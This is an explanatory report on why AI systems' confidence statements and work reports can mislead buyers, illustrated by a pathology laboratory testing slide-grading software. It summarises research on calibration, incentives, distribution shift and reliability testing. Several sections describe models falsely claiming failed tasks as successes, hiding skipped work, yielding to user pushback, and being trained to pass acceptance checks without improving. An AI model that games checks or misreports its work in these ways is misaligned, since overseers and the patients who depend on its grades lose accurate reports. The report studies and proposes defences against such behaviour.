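After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences. Raters pick the answer they prefer from each pair, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedging, the language model will learn to hedge less, whether or not it is right more often.

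*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters marked down expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty. One reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with an added expression of certainty 0.82, and statements with an expression of doubt −1.86. Models that had been through preference training used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while models at earlier stages did the opposite.

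The raters' dislike of hedging is partly reasonable, since "carcinoma" is a more useful answer than "possibly carcinoma" when both are right. But Leng, Huang and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models favour confidence in bad answers too. The researchers gave one copy of an answer a confidence score between 7 and 10 and another copy a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when raters had rejected the answer.

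Leng and colleagues conclude that preference training makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Mistral 7B's calibration error rose in most comparisons, usually by very little, while Llama 3 8B's fell in nine of twelve. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and calibration error add up to almost 1 before and after training, so the model probably stated close to 100% confidence throughout, and its calibration improved only because it made fewer mistakes. A buyer who saw the calibration error fall might wrongly conclude that the model had become better at judging its own answers.

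Correcting one fault in a model may encourage another. Developers sometimes penalise long answers because reward models also tend to favour length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such a penalty removes hedges and pushes the model towards confident wording instead, but does not test this directly.

### Admissions that training leaves to chance

Work reports may go wrong for the simpler reason that nothing in the training addresses them. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. They first taught the model to report its failures, then rewarded it only for solving puzzles. They repeated the second stage 20 times with different random seeds. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures the model admitted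 ranged from 26% to 90%.

Admissions fell only from 68% to 63% on average, and half of the runs ended above the starting level, so the reward did not push the model steadily towards concealment. Chance seems to have decided the outcome. In the test with the widest spread of eight, ten copies of the same half-trained model continued training with only their later random choices differing, and ended up admitting between 11% and 88% of their failures. Even changing the size of the portions in which the training data was processed, which affects only rounding errors, produced admission rates ranging from 19% to 85%.

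The same thing happened with a phrase unrelated to failure. When the training examples contained "Thanks for the question" but gave no rule for using it, its frequency later ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use the phrase, the model followed the rule perfectly to the end in 19 of 20 runs.

These were small models working on puzzles, and the researchers saw less variation in some other model families. Still, two versions of a laboratory's software could grade slides equally well but differ greatly in how often they report having skipped some. The laboratory couldn't tell from the accuracy figures which version it had.

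### What a free claim is worth

Makers have their own reasons to let a model overclaim. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that nobody can check and that the speaker loses nothing by making. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such claims can convey little when the speaker and listener want different things.

Suppose a program's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, and the maker wants the buyer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The maker can't credibly report the exact figure, because if the buyer believed it, the maker would add 0.1. At best, the maker can credibly say whether the quality is below or above 0.3, and the buyer will then estimate 0.15 or 0.65. A maker whose program is at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so a maker does best by claiming "above 0.3" only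 when it is true. If the maker wants the estimate to be 0.25 or more too high, the buyer can't learn anything from the maker's claims.

A maker who gets paid only if the buyer accepts the program wants the highest possible reliability estimate, whether the program is good or bad. Every maker will then make the same claim, so its likelihood ratio will be 1 and it won't help the buyer tell good programs from bad ones. Since makers decide how to train their models, a model's "I am 95% accurate" may just be the maker's own unverified claim in another form. The claim is better evidence if the buyer can check it later and penalize the maker if it is false.

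An informative self-report can lose its value once it counts towards acceptance, because the maker can train the program to report differently without making it more accurate. If the laboratory requires a low calibration error, the maker can train the program to state its average accuracy every time, as Model A did. The program would pass, but its report wouldn't help the pathologist judge any single slide. If the laboratory rejects programs that report unfinished work, the maker may find that the version that never mentions unread slides sells best. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to deceive, if they just keep whichever version passes.

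### Rewarding the true probability

One remedy is to include stated confidence in the training reward. The Brier score suits this purpose because it is a proper scoring rule, and because exaggeration makes it worse by a predictable amount. The expected score from the first section can be rearranged as

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

so misstating the probability adds $(c-p)^2$. Stating 95% when the true probability is 70% adds $0.25^2=0.0625$.

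On its own, however, the Brier score also rewards a useless strategy. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues avoid this by giving one point for a right answer and then subtracting the Brier score. The expected reward is

$$p-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest confidence would earn $0.5+\ln 0.5\approx-0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by getting the question wrong on purpose.

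Damani and colleagues compared this reward with right-or-wrong grading on the questions about short passages, and then on six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
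| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Asking the other model to analyse its uncertainty, without the new reward, reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The new reward also helped on unfamiliar questions, but the calibration error of 0.21 is too large for a pathologist to treat the percentages as accurate. The model also sometimes stated high confidence in several answers to the same question when only one could be right.

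In a version trained on mathematics, the researchers first showed the model 500 worked examples of how to discuss uncertainty. This gave the best calibration of any method on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. But accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples, possibly because the extra training erased some of the model's earlier learning.

A buyer could also leave the model unchanged and train a separate one to judge its answers. On the familiar questions, such a judge had a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, close to the results of the new reward. Its AUROC fell to 0.58 on unfamiliar questions. This approach also requires running two large models instead of one.

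Later work casts doubt on how well calibration rewards work for models that already reason at length. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three such models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and mostly gave a few high values even when they were wrong. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with Damani's reward reduced its calibration error but did not improve its AUROC. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

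This happens because this kind of training has the model produce answers, then makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A model that almost never states 30% confidence is almost never rewarded for stating it when 30% would be right. It can lower its average confidence by moving from 100% to 90%, but it doesn't learn which answers should get much lower confidence.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of training on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, a right answer would get a target of $(0.4+1)/2=70\%$ and a wrong one $(0.4+0)/2=20\%$. The model learned to state low confidence on the wrong answers without being trained to imitate their reasoning.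 Across 16 benchmarks and five training methods, the added stage improved calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

Developers can also use a model's stated confidence in preference training without changing the reward model. Leng and colleagues adjusted the reward model's scores during training, so that high confidence raised the score of a better-than-average answer and lowered the score of a worse one. On a set of common-sense questions, this cut Llama's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05 compared with ordinary preference training, but AUROC stayed at 0.58. Llama's stated confidence became more accurate on average but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method needs no answer key, but it treats answers that people would like as if they were right, and a laboratory would want a better standard for biopsy grades.

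### Teaching a model to admit faults

A model may make fewer false reports about its work if training directly rewards it for admitting faults. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a model write a separate "confession" after its main answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession for honesty and kept that reward separate, so admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. Feng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that rewarding honest reports can be effective.

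The method depends on a grader who can recognise an honest confession. If the model skipped 50 slides and the grader doesn't notice, training will reward the model for falsely saying that nothing went wrong. Rewards also can't strengthen a behaviour the model never shows. In Feng's experiments with programming tasks, direct rewards could restore admissions that had become rare, but not ones that had disappeared.

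*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains with ordinary examples instead of rewards. The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, which made 770 short conversations. In each, the user asks whether the model's previous answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. Half of the answers are right, so the model can't succeed by always confessing. This balance also matters to a buyer, because an agent that admits fault after every job would give the laboratory no more information than one that never does.

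Feng and colleagues tried to preserve honest reporting without rewarding it. They penalised the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, but only on puzzles it had failed. Over 20 runs, the standard deviation of the rate at which the model admitted failure fell from 19 percentage points to 9. The average rate stayed about the same, and the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. With a larger version of the model, the share of failures it falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, the share it didn't mention fell from 21% to 2%, and it solved slightly more puzzles. The penalty can only preserve honest reporting that the model already has, so it wouldn't help a model that started out making false reports.

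### Using signals inside the model

Some researchers think models already carry fairly good information about their own accuracy but fail to put it into words. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this with a probe, a simple formula fitted to the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model solved each problem over repeated attempts, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The model's stated confidence was associated with a different pattern in those numbers, almost unrelated to the one the probe used.

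Miao and Ungar then used the probe to adjust the models' stated confidence. For each problem, the probe estimated the model's percentage chance of success. In a separate pass, the researchers asked the model how confident it was and altered its internal numbers by the amount that had produced that percentage in earlier trials. On a set of mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

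The figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers averaged 50 confidence statements for each problem and compared the average with the success rate over 50 attempts. A pathologist would normally get one statement about one grade. The method also needs two passes, since the model's accuracy fell when the researchers altered its confidence while it was solving the problem. They tested calibration only on mathematics and in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

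The probe seems more useful to a laboratory than the altered statement, because it produces the estimate before the model states anything and the laboratory could read it directly. The laboratory would need access to the model's internal numbers, which many suppliers don't give, and a set of scored cases to fit the probe.

Training a model to report such information by itself is harder. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered his method and criteria and tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and Cacioli trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

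To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli had kept only questions it usually got right. Nearly all the remaining examples therefore had a target of 95%, and the model learned to state 95%. When he put the other 893 questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at chance, so the gain came from the content of the targets.

The repair was not part of the registered plan, so it needs a new test. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points with the repair, and the model now stated either 5% or 95% confidence for nearly every answer. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers at 5% were right 22% of the time. A laboratory could use these scores to flag answers that are more likely to be wrong, but could not read them as the probability that an answer is right.

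### Contracts that make exaggeration expensive

All these remedies are in the maker's hands, and a buyer usually can't see whether the maker has applied them. A contract can give the maker a reason to do so. (A later section covers legal penalties for false product claims.)

Under a warranty, the maker pays when the program is wrong. Suppose one maker's program gets 1% of slides wrong and another's gets 5% wrong, and each maker knows its own figure. A warranty of \$200 per wrong grade would cost the first maker an average of \$2 per slide and the second \$10. If the laboratory pays \$5 more per slide for a program with a warranty, only the maker of the better program will profit from offering one. The offer is then good evidence of quality, even if the maker's statements are not.

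The warranty works only if the laboratory discovers the errors. If it discovers one in five, the expected costs fall to \$0.40 and \$2, and both makers will offer the warranty. The laboratory could compensate by raising the payment to \$1,000, provided the maker has the money to pay. The parties also have to agree on who decides that a grade was wrong. If the maker decides, the warranty may be worth very little. The maker needs protection too, because the laboratory could submit blurred slides and collect the payments.

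Tying payment to a scoring rule makes the maker pay for misstated confidence, not only for errors as a warranty does. The laboratory could pay a fixed fee per slide minus \$10 times the Brier score for that slide. By the formula above, a program that states 95% when the true probability is 70% would cost its maker an average of \$0.625 more per slide than one that states 70%. Instead of checking every slide, the laboratory can check a random one in 50 and multiply the deduction by 50. This leaves the average deduction the same, as long as neither the maker nor the program can tell which slides the laboratory will check.

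This incentive can easily be too weak. Over 10,000 slides, the exaggeration would cost the maker \$6,250, which is little if it helps win a \$200,000 contract. Confidence gating creates a similar problem. Suppose the program may act alone when its confidence reaches 90%, and the maker earns an extra \$4 for each slide it handles alone. For a slide with a true probability of 89%, stating 90% costs the maker a tenth of a cent and earns \$4. A larger deduction discourages large exaggerations, but some slides will always be close enough to the threshold that a small exaggeration is profitable. It would be better to pay the maker the same amount whether or not a person reviews the slide.

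*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Stephen Bates and colleagues, 2022) considers a regulator who must decide whether to approve products whose makers know more about them than the regulator does. Its main example is drug approval, but the reasoning applies to software. Suppose a laboratory's acceptance test passes 5% of bad programs by luck, entering the test costs a maker \$50,000, and a contract is worth \$2 million. A maker who knows that its program is bad still gains $0.05\times\$2{,}000{,}000-\$50{,}000=\$50{,}000$ on average by entering. The test will then attract bad programs, and many of the programs that pass may be bad, even though only 5% of bad programs pass.

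The remedy is to make sure that the maker of a bad program can't expect to profit from the test. If $\alpha$ is the chance that a bad program passes, $V$ the value of the contract and $C$ the cost of entering, the laboratory needs

$$\alpha V\le C.$$

It could reduce the false-pass rate to 2.5% or raise the cost of entering to \$100,000. Bates and colleagues extend this to a menu of contracts in which the maker's reward depends on how strong the test results are. Makers with good reason to trust their products will choose contracts that pay well for strong results, and the others will stay away. Entering thus becomes a kind of claim about the product, and the maker loses money if the claim is wrong.

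This works only if makers know roughly how good their programs are, and some may overestimate them. The false-pass rate must also really be 5%. If the maker has seen the test slides, a bad program may pass because it has memorised the diagnoses, and the calculation will be wrong. The laboratory therefore has to choose the slides itself, have its own pathologists establish the diagnoses, and keep both from the maker until the program has submitted its grades.

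## Does calibration measured in a test hold up in use?

An acceptance test only shows how well a program's stated confidence matched its accuracy on the laboratory's slides, with one prompt and one version of the model, even if the maker never sees those slides. If the slides, the prompt or the model version changes, a program that passed can become badly overconfident.

### A different mix of cases

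Suppose a laboratory tests a program on 1,000 slides. On the 900 that show familiar kinds of tissue, the program states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. On the other 100, which are unfamiliar, it states 90% confidence and is right only 60% of the time. The laboratory then starts taking work from a new clinic, and half of the slides it receives are now unfamiliar.

| | Unfamiliar slides | Average stated confidence | Right | Gap |
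|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 10% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 3 points |
| In use | 50% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 15 points |

The program has not changed. Its accuracy has fallen by 14 points, but its average confidence has fallen by only two, so the percentages give the pathologist almost no warning. AUROC has risen from 0.70 to 0.75 because more of the errors now fall among the slides rated at 90%. A laboratory that tracked only discrimination would conclude that the program's confidence had become more useful.

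It can be hard to guess which cases will be unfamiliar to a model. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 750 English trivia questions, then the same questions in Marathi, an Indian language with much less text online. A third set had 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote from local news stories. The models gave one confidence before answering and another afterwards. These are the calibration errors:

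| | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation made little difference to GPT and somewhat more to Claude, but both were much worse on the local questions. Claude's AUROC after answering also fell, from 0.70 on the English trivia to 0.62 on the local questions. Kale cautions that local content may not explain the whole gap, because the local questions also differed in other ways, and people graded them with partial credit while a program marked the trivia. Still, a change that looks large to a person, such as a new language, may do less harm than a change in what the model has to know.

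Training a model for calibration helps only partly. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training on mathematics problems with its method also lowered calibration error on two other sets of questions, but concludes that calibration under distribution shift remains difficult. A model that recognises when it is being tested may also behave differently in use.

### New prompts and new tools

A laboratory may reword a program's prompt after accepting it, perhaps to get shorter reports. Small changes of wording seem fairly safe. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed quite stable after such changes, though less so in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger changes are less predictable. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared five prompt styles on questions about cause and effect, and none consistently gave the best calibration. Asking one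 small model to reason step by step lowered its calibration error on three sets of questions but did not consistently improve its AUROC.

Giving a model a new tool can make it more accurate but make its remaining errors harder to catch. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, either a search engine or a tool for running code, and compared its confidence on the questions it got wrong both with and without the tool. On one set of factual questions, training the model to search raised its accuracy from 16% to 43%, but also raised its average confidence in those wrong answers from 88% to 95%. On competition mathematics, training it to use code lowered its average confidence in such answers from 97% to 88%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy but make the model more certain, while running code gives it definite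 feedback. If a laboratory lets a model act alone when its confidence is above 90%, adding a search tool could therefore let through errors that the threshold used to stop.

Evidence from larger models is weaker. In *Look It Up* (2025), Kale reports that web search made GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models more accurate but overconfident. However, the figures are inconsistent. With search, GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 9.3 points, but Kale reports a calibration error of 17 points.

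### Users who push back

Testers usually ask the program for a grade once, but a pathologist who disagrees may argue with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models factual questions and then sent each a message meant to talk it out of its answer. The calibration error of stated confidence rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42. A separate small network that read the models' internal numbers kept the error below 0.10 after each message.

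Leading models also change their answers under pressure, though not always for the worse. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven such models about 760,000 times, with and without a line of pushback from the user. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 to 65 percentage points depending on the wording. It often redid the calculation when challenged. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion. When Haiku showed no new calculation, it switched answers 98% of the time.

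The wording of a challenge also affects how often a model changes its verdict. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, while a mild objection that offered no alternative raised it by only 5. With Haiku, the objection had the larger effect, raising the rate by 22 points, compared with 13 for the opposing opinion. Huang and Zhang measured changed answers, not stated confidence, so their results don't show whether the leading models' calibration also gets worse. But a laboratory that tested the program's confidence on first answers can't assume the results apply to answers given after an argument. It could record the grade and confidence before anyone replies, or challenge both right and wrong grades during the test and score the program's confidence again afterwards.

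### A new model under the same name

Many buyers reach a model through an endpoint, an online address at which a provider runs it. The provider can change the model or the software around it without changing the address. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These fluctuate a little even when the provider changes nothing, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts.

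The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models with public weights, which a buyer might have expected to be more stable. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method can detect a very small adjustment to a model, but it can't show what changed or whether calibration suffered.

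Some changes do affect behaviour noticeably. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even an announced upgrade that improves accuracy could worsen calibration, since the most accurate model that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested was not the best calibrated. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that after an unannounced upgrade, the model named in a buyer's compliance documents may not be the one in service.

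### Why new slides are not enough without diagnoses

Once the program is in use, a laboratory has plenty of new slides and stated confidences but few confirmed diagnoses. Calculating the program's current accuracy from the slides and confidences alone would save a great deal of work, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible without assumptions about what has changed.

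In their argument, the laboratory knows everything about the test cases, including the right answers, and everything about the new cases except the right answers. Accuracy on the new cases depends on how often each kind of slide goes with each diagnosis, and that relationship may have changed. If more than one relationship fits what the laboratory knows, the program's accuracy may differ between them, and the slides can't show which one is true. The program's confidence can't show this either, because the program computes that confidence from the same slides.

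For example, suppose a program reports cancer whenever a slide has a dark patch. In a test of 1,000 slides, 100 show cancer. The patch appears on 90 of those and on 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so the program is right 90% of the time. In use, half of all slides have the patch. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The clinic now sees more patients with patches, but a patch means what it did before. Half of the slides with patches show cancer, and 98.8% of the others are healthy, so accuracy is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.988\approx74\%$. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
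- The clinic now sees more patients with cancer, but cancer looks as it did before. For half of the slides to have patches, half of the patients must have cancer, since $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$. The program is right on 90% of both groups, so accuracy is still 90%. This is label shift.

The slides, grades and confidences could be identical in both cases, and then a method that gives the right estimate for one will be wrong by 16 points for the other. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a similar result for calibration. If a program might be right on either half or all of certain slides, any single percentage it states for them will be at least 25 points off in one of the two situations.

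The laboratory can make estimates if it makes an assumption about the change. Under covariate shift, it can reweight its test results to match the new mix of slides. In the first example, with half the slides unfamiliar, this gives $0.5\times95\%+0.5\times60\%=77.5\%$, which is exactly right. The laboratory needs to recognise which slides are unfamiliar, but it doesn't need their diagnoses. It also needs test cases of every kind that occurs in use, because reweighting can't make up for kinds the test left out.

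Garg and colleagues proposed another method. The tester finds a confidence threshold such that the share of test cases above it equals the program's accuracy in the test. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimate of the program's accuracy on those cases. On a range of image and text classifiers, the method's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But in the first example, the estimate would be 50% when the true figure is 77.5%, because the best available threshold lies between 90% and 95%, and half of the new slides fall above it.

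More recent work covers more complicated situations. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with population changes that occur together with data faults. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates performance in use when the mix of cases differs and only some past cases have known outcomes, as when a hospital confirms a diagnosis only in patients who have surgery. The method assumes that the recorded data explain which patients have a confirmed diagnosis, and that past and future cases overlap enough. A laboratory can't fully verify these assumptions without diagnoses from the new cases.

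### What a tester can do

The laboratory can start by scoring each important group of slides separately, such as those from each clinic, scanner and type of tissue. The test should include a larger share of unfamiliar slides than the laboratory expects to receive, because 100 unfamiliar slides in a test of 1,000 barely affect the overall result and may be too few to judge separately (the next section covers sample sizes). The program might then pass for familiar tissue only, with every other slide going to a pathologist.

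The acceptance decision should name the exact version of the model, along with its prompt, settings and tools. If the model's weights are public, the laboratory can run a fixed copy on its own computers. Otherwise, the contract can require the provider to announce any change. If the provider supplies token probabilities, the laboratory can also watch for unannounced changes, as Chauvin and colleagues did. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block any update that fails set standards until someone has reviewed it.

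*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on two sets of cases, one that stays the same and one with new, shifted cases. On the fixed set, the tester can measure how often the outcome changes between version $t$ and version $t+1$:

$$D_{t,t+1}=P\bigl(g_t(x)\ne g_{t+1}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with case $x$, such as grading it alone or sending it to a person. If the two versions handle 20 of 500 slides differently, $D$ is 4%, and the laboratory should look at those 20. $D$ doesn't show whether the update made the program better or worse. It also misses any slide that the program still grades alone but now grades wrongly, so the laboratory has to score the grades and confidences as well.

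A new prompt, tool, scanner or patient group should also trigger a retest. To detect slower changes, the laboratory needs to have pathologists diagnose a random sample of recent slides at regular intervals. If it uses confidence gating, the sample has to include slides that the program graded alone. Otherwise, pathologists would see only the low-confidence cases, and nobody would notice if the high-confidence grades became less accurate.

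Even a small sample can reveal a large problem. In the first example, the program's stated confidence implies 7 or 8 errors in every 100 slides, but a random sample of 100 would contain 22 or 23 on average. The new diagnoses can also help correct the percentages. Afrin and Shihab tested ways to recalibrate models that judge other models' answers; most of the judging models were small. A correction fitted to another type of task did harm in 34% of cases, while a simpler correction fitted to just 16 scored answers from the new task did harm in 9%.

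## How much testing does a reliability claim need, and can self-reports reduce it?

A random sample of 100 slides can reveal that a program has become much worse, but it is too small to establish very high accuracy. Even if the program grades all 100 correctly, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence only that it is right at least 97% of the time. Showing higher accuracy takes many more diagnosed slides, so a laboratory would like to replace some of the diagnoses with the program's stated confidence.

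### Counting flawless trials

Suppose a program grades each slide correctly with probability $R$, and an error on one slide makes an error on the next no more or less likely. The chance that it grades $n$ slides in a row correctly is $R^n$. To show a reliability of at least $R$ with 95% confidence, the laboratory needs a test that a program at or below $R$ would pass at most 5% of the time. So $R^n$ must be no more than 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

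$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(R)}.$$

For 99% reliability the formula gives 298.07, so the program has to grade 299 slides without an error.

| Reliability to show | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Each extra nine multiplies the work by about ten. A handy approximation is three divided by the error rate.

The 95% measures how reliably the test rejects bad programs, not what share of the programs that pass are good. One way to counter makers who gamble on a lucky pass is to halve the false-pass rate to 2.5%, which takes 368 slides instead of 299.

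A zero-failure test can also reject good programs. A program that is right 99.5% of the time would fail the 299-slide test more often than not, and even one that is right 99.9% of the time would fail about a quarter of the time. If the laboratory allows one error, it needs 473 slides to support the same 99% claim, and the 99.9% program then passes 92% of the time. The laboratory has to decide how many errors to allow before the test starts, because if it extends a failed test until the program passes, it will accept bad programs more than 5% of the time.

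The trials also have to be independent. If 299 slides come from 30 patients, one patient's unusual tissue may cause ten errors or none, so the test is much weaker than one with 299 independent slides.

### Claims that testing can't reach

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion. A tester running a single copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Such strict requirements can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance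 of a failure over 30 years.

Pathology software has the same problem at lower reliability targets. To show that it makes no more than one error in a million slides, a laboratory would need it to grade about three million slides without an error. At five minutes per diagnosis, checking those grades would take pathologists 250,000 hours. Faster computers don't help much, because someone still has to check each answer.

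Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a person should believe after a flawless test. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Someone who expects a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must practically have expected that before the test, so almost all of their confidence would come from something other than the test.

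This creates what Butler and Finelli call a "great incentive to create models" that produce the required number. In one such model, separate teams write three programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

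The same multiplication can be applied to an AI system's self-checks. Suppose a program is wrong on one slide in 1,000, and its maker believes it flags all but one in 1,000 of its errors. Multiplying the two rates gives one unflagged error per million slides. This is valid if the second rate holds for the program's actual errors. But to show that with 95% confidence, the laboratory would need 2,995 errors, all flagged. At one error per 1,000 slides, the laboratory would have to diagnose about three million slides to find that many. It could add difficult slides to collect errors faster, but the program might be better at flagging its errors on those slides than its ordinary errors.

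A buyer might instead add the self-report to other evidence, such as the maker's good record. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record can contribute only a little. If all eight products made with a development method have succeeded, someone with no earlier opinion should give the ninth only a 90% chance of success. They find that combining such a record with a long flawless test raises confidence only modestly.

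A self-report would be even harder to weigh, because its likelihood ratio depends on comparing programs that make one error in a million slides with programs that make more. Sorting programs into those groups would require the test that was too long to run.

### Testing a "99% sure" label

The zero-failure formula applies to labels as well as to whole programs. If a program marks some of its grades "99% sure", the laboratory needs 299 grades with that label, all correct, to show that such grades are right at least 99% of the time. If the program uses the label on only 5% of slides, the laboratory would need a random sample of about 6,000 slides to get 299 with the label. If it runs the program first, its pathologists need to diagnose only those 299.

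Those 299 grades can show only that the label is not too high, and they give little evidence about whether 99% is the right figure. If three of them are wrong, as the label implies, the true accuracy could plausibly be anything from about 97.1% to 99.8%. A laboratory that wants to check several labels, or one label at several clinics, needs a separate set of diagnosed slides for each.

A label can still reduce the testing by letting the laboratory make a narrower claim. Suppose a program marks 9,000 of 10,000 slides "99% sure" and gets ten of them wrong, along with 90 of the other 1,000. Its overall accuracy is 99%, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing a 299-slide test of all its work. If the laboratory tests only the slides marked "99% sure", the chance rises to 72%. The laboratory could then let the program grade those slides alone and send the remaining tenth to a pathologist.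 It would use the label to sort the slides, but would still check the program's diagnoses to measure how well the sorting works.

### Right on average and right every time

Two programs can have the same average accuracy of 97% but differ in how consistently they read the same slide. Suppose one always fails on the same three slides in every 100, while the other has a 3% chance of failing each time it reads any slide. If each program reads every slide four times, the first will be right all four times on 97% of slides, and the second on only $0.97^4\approx89\%$.

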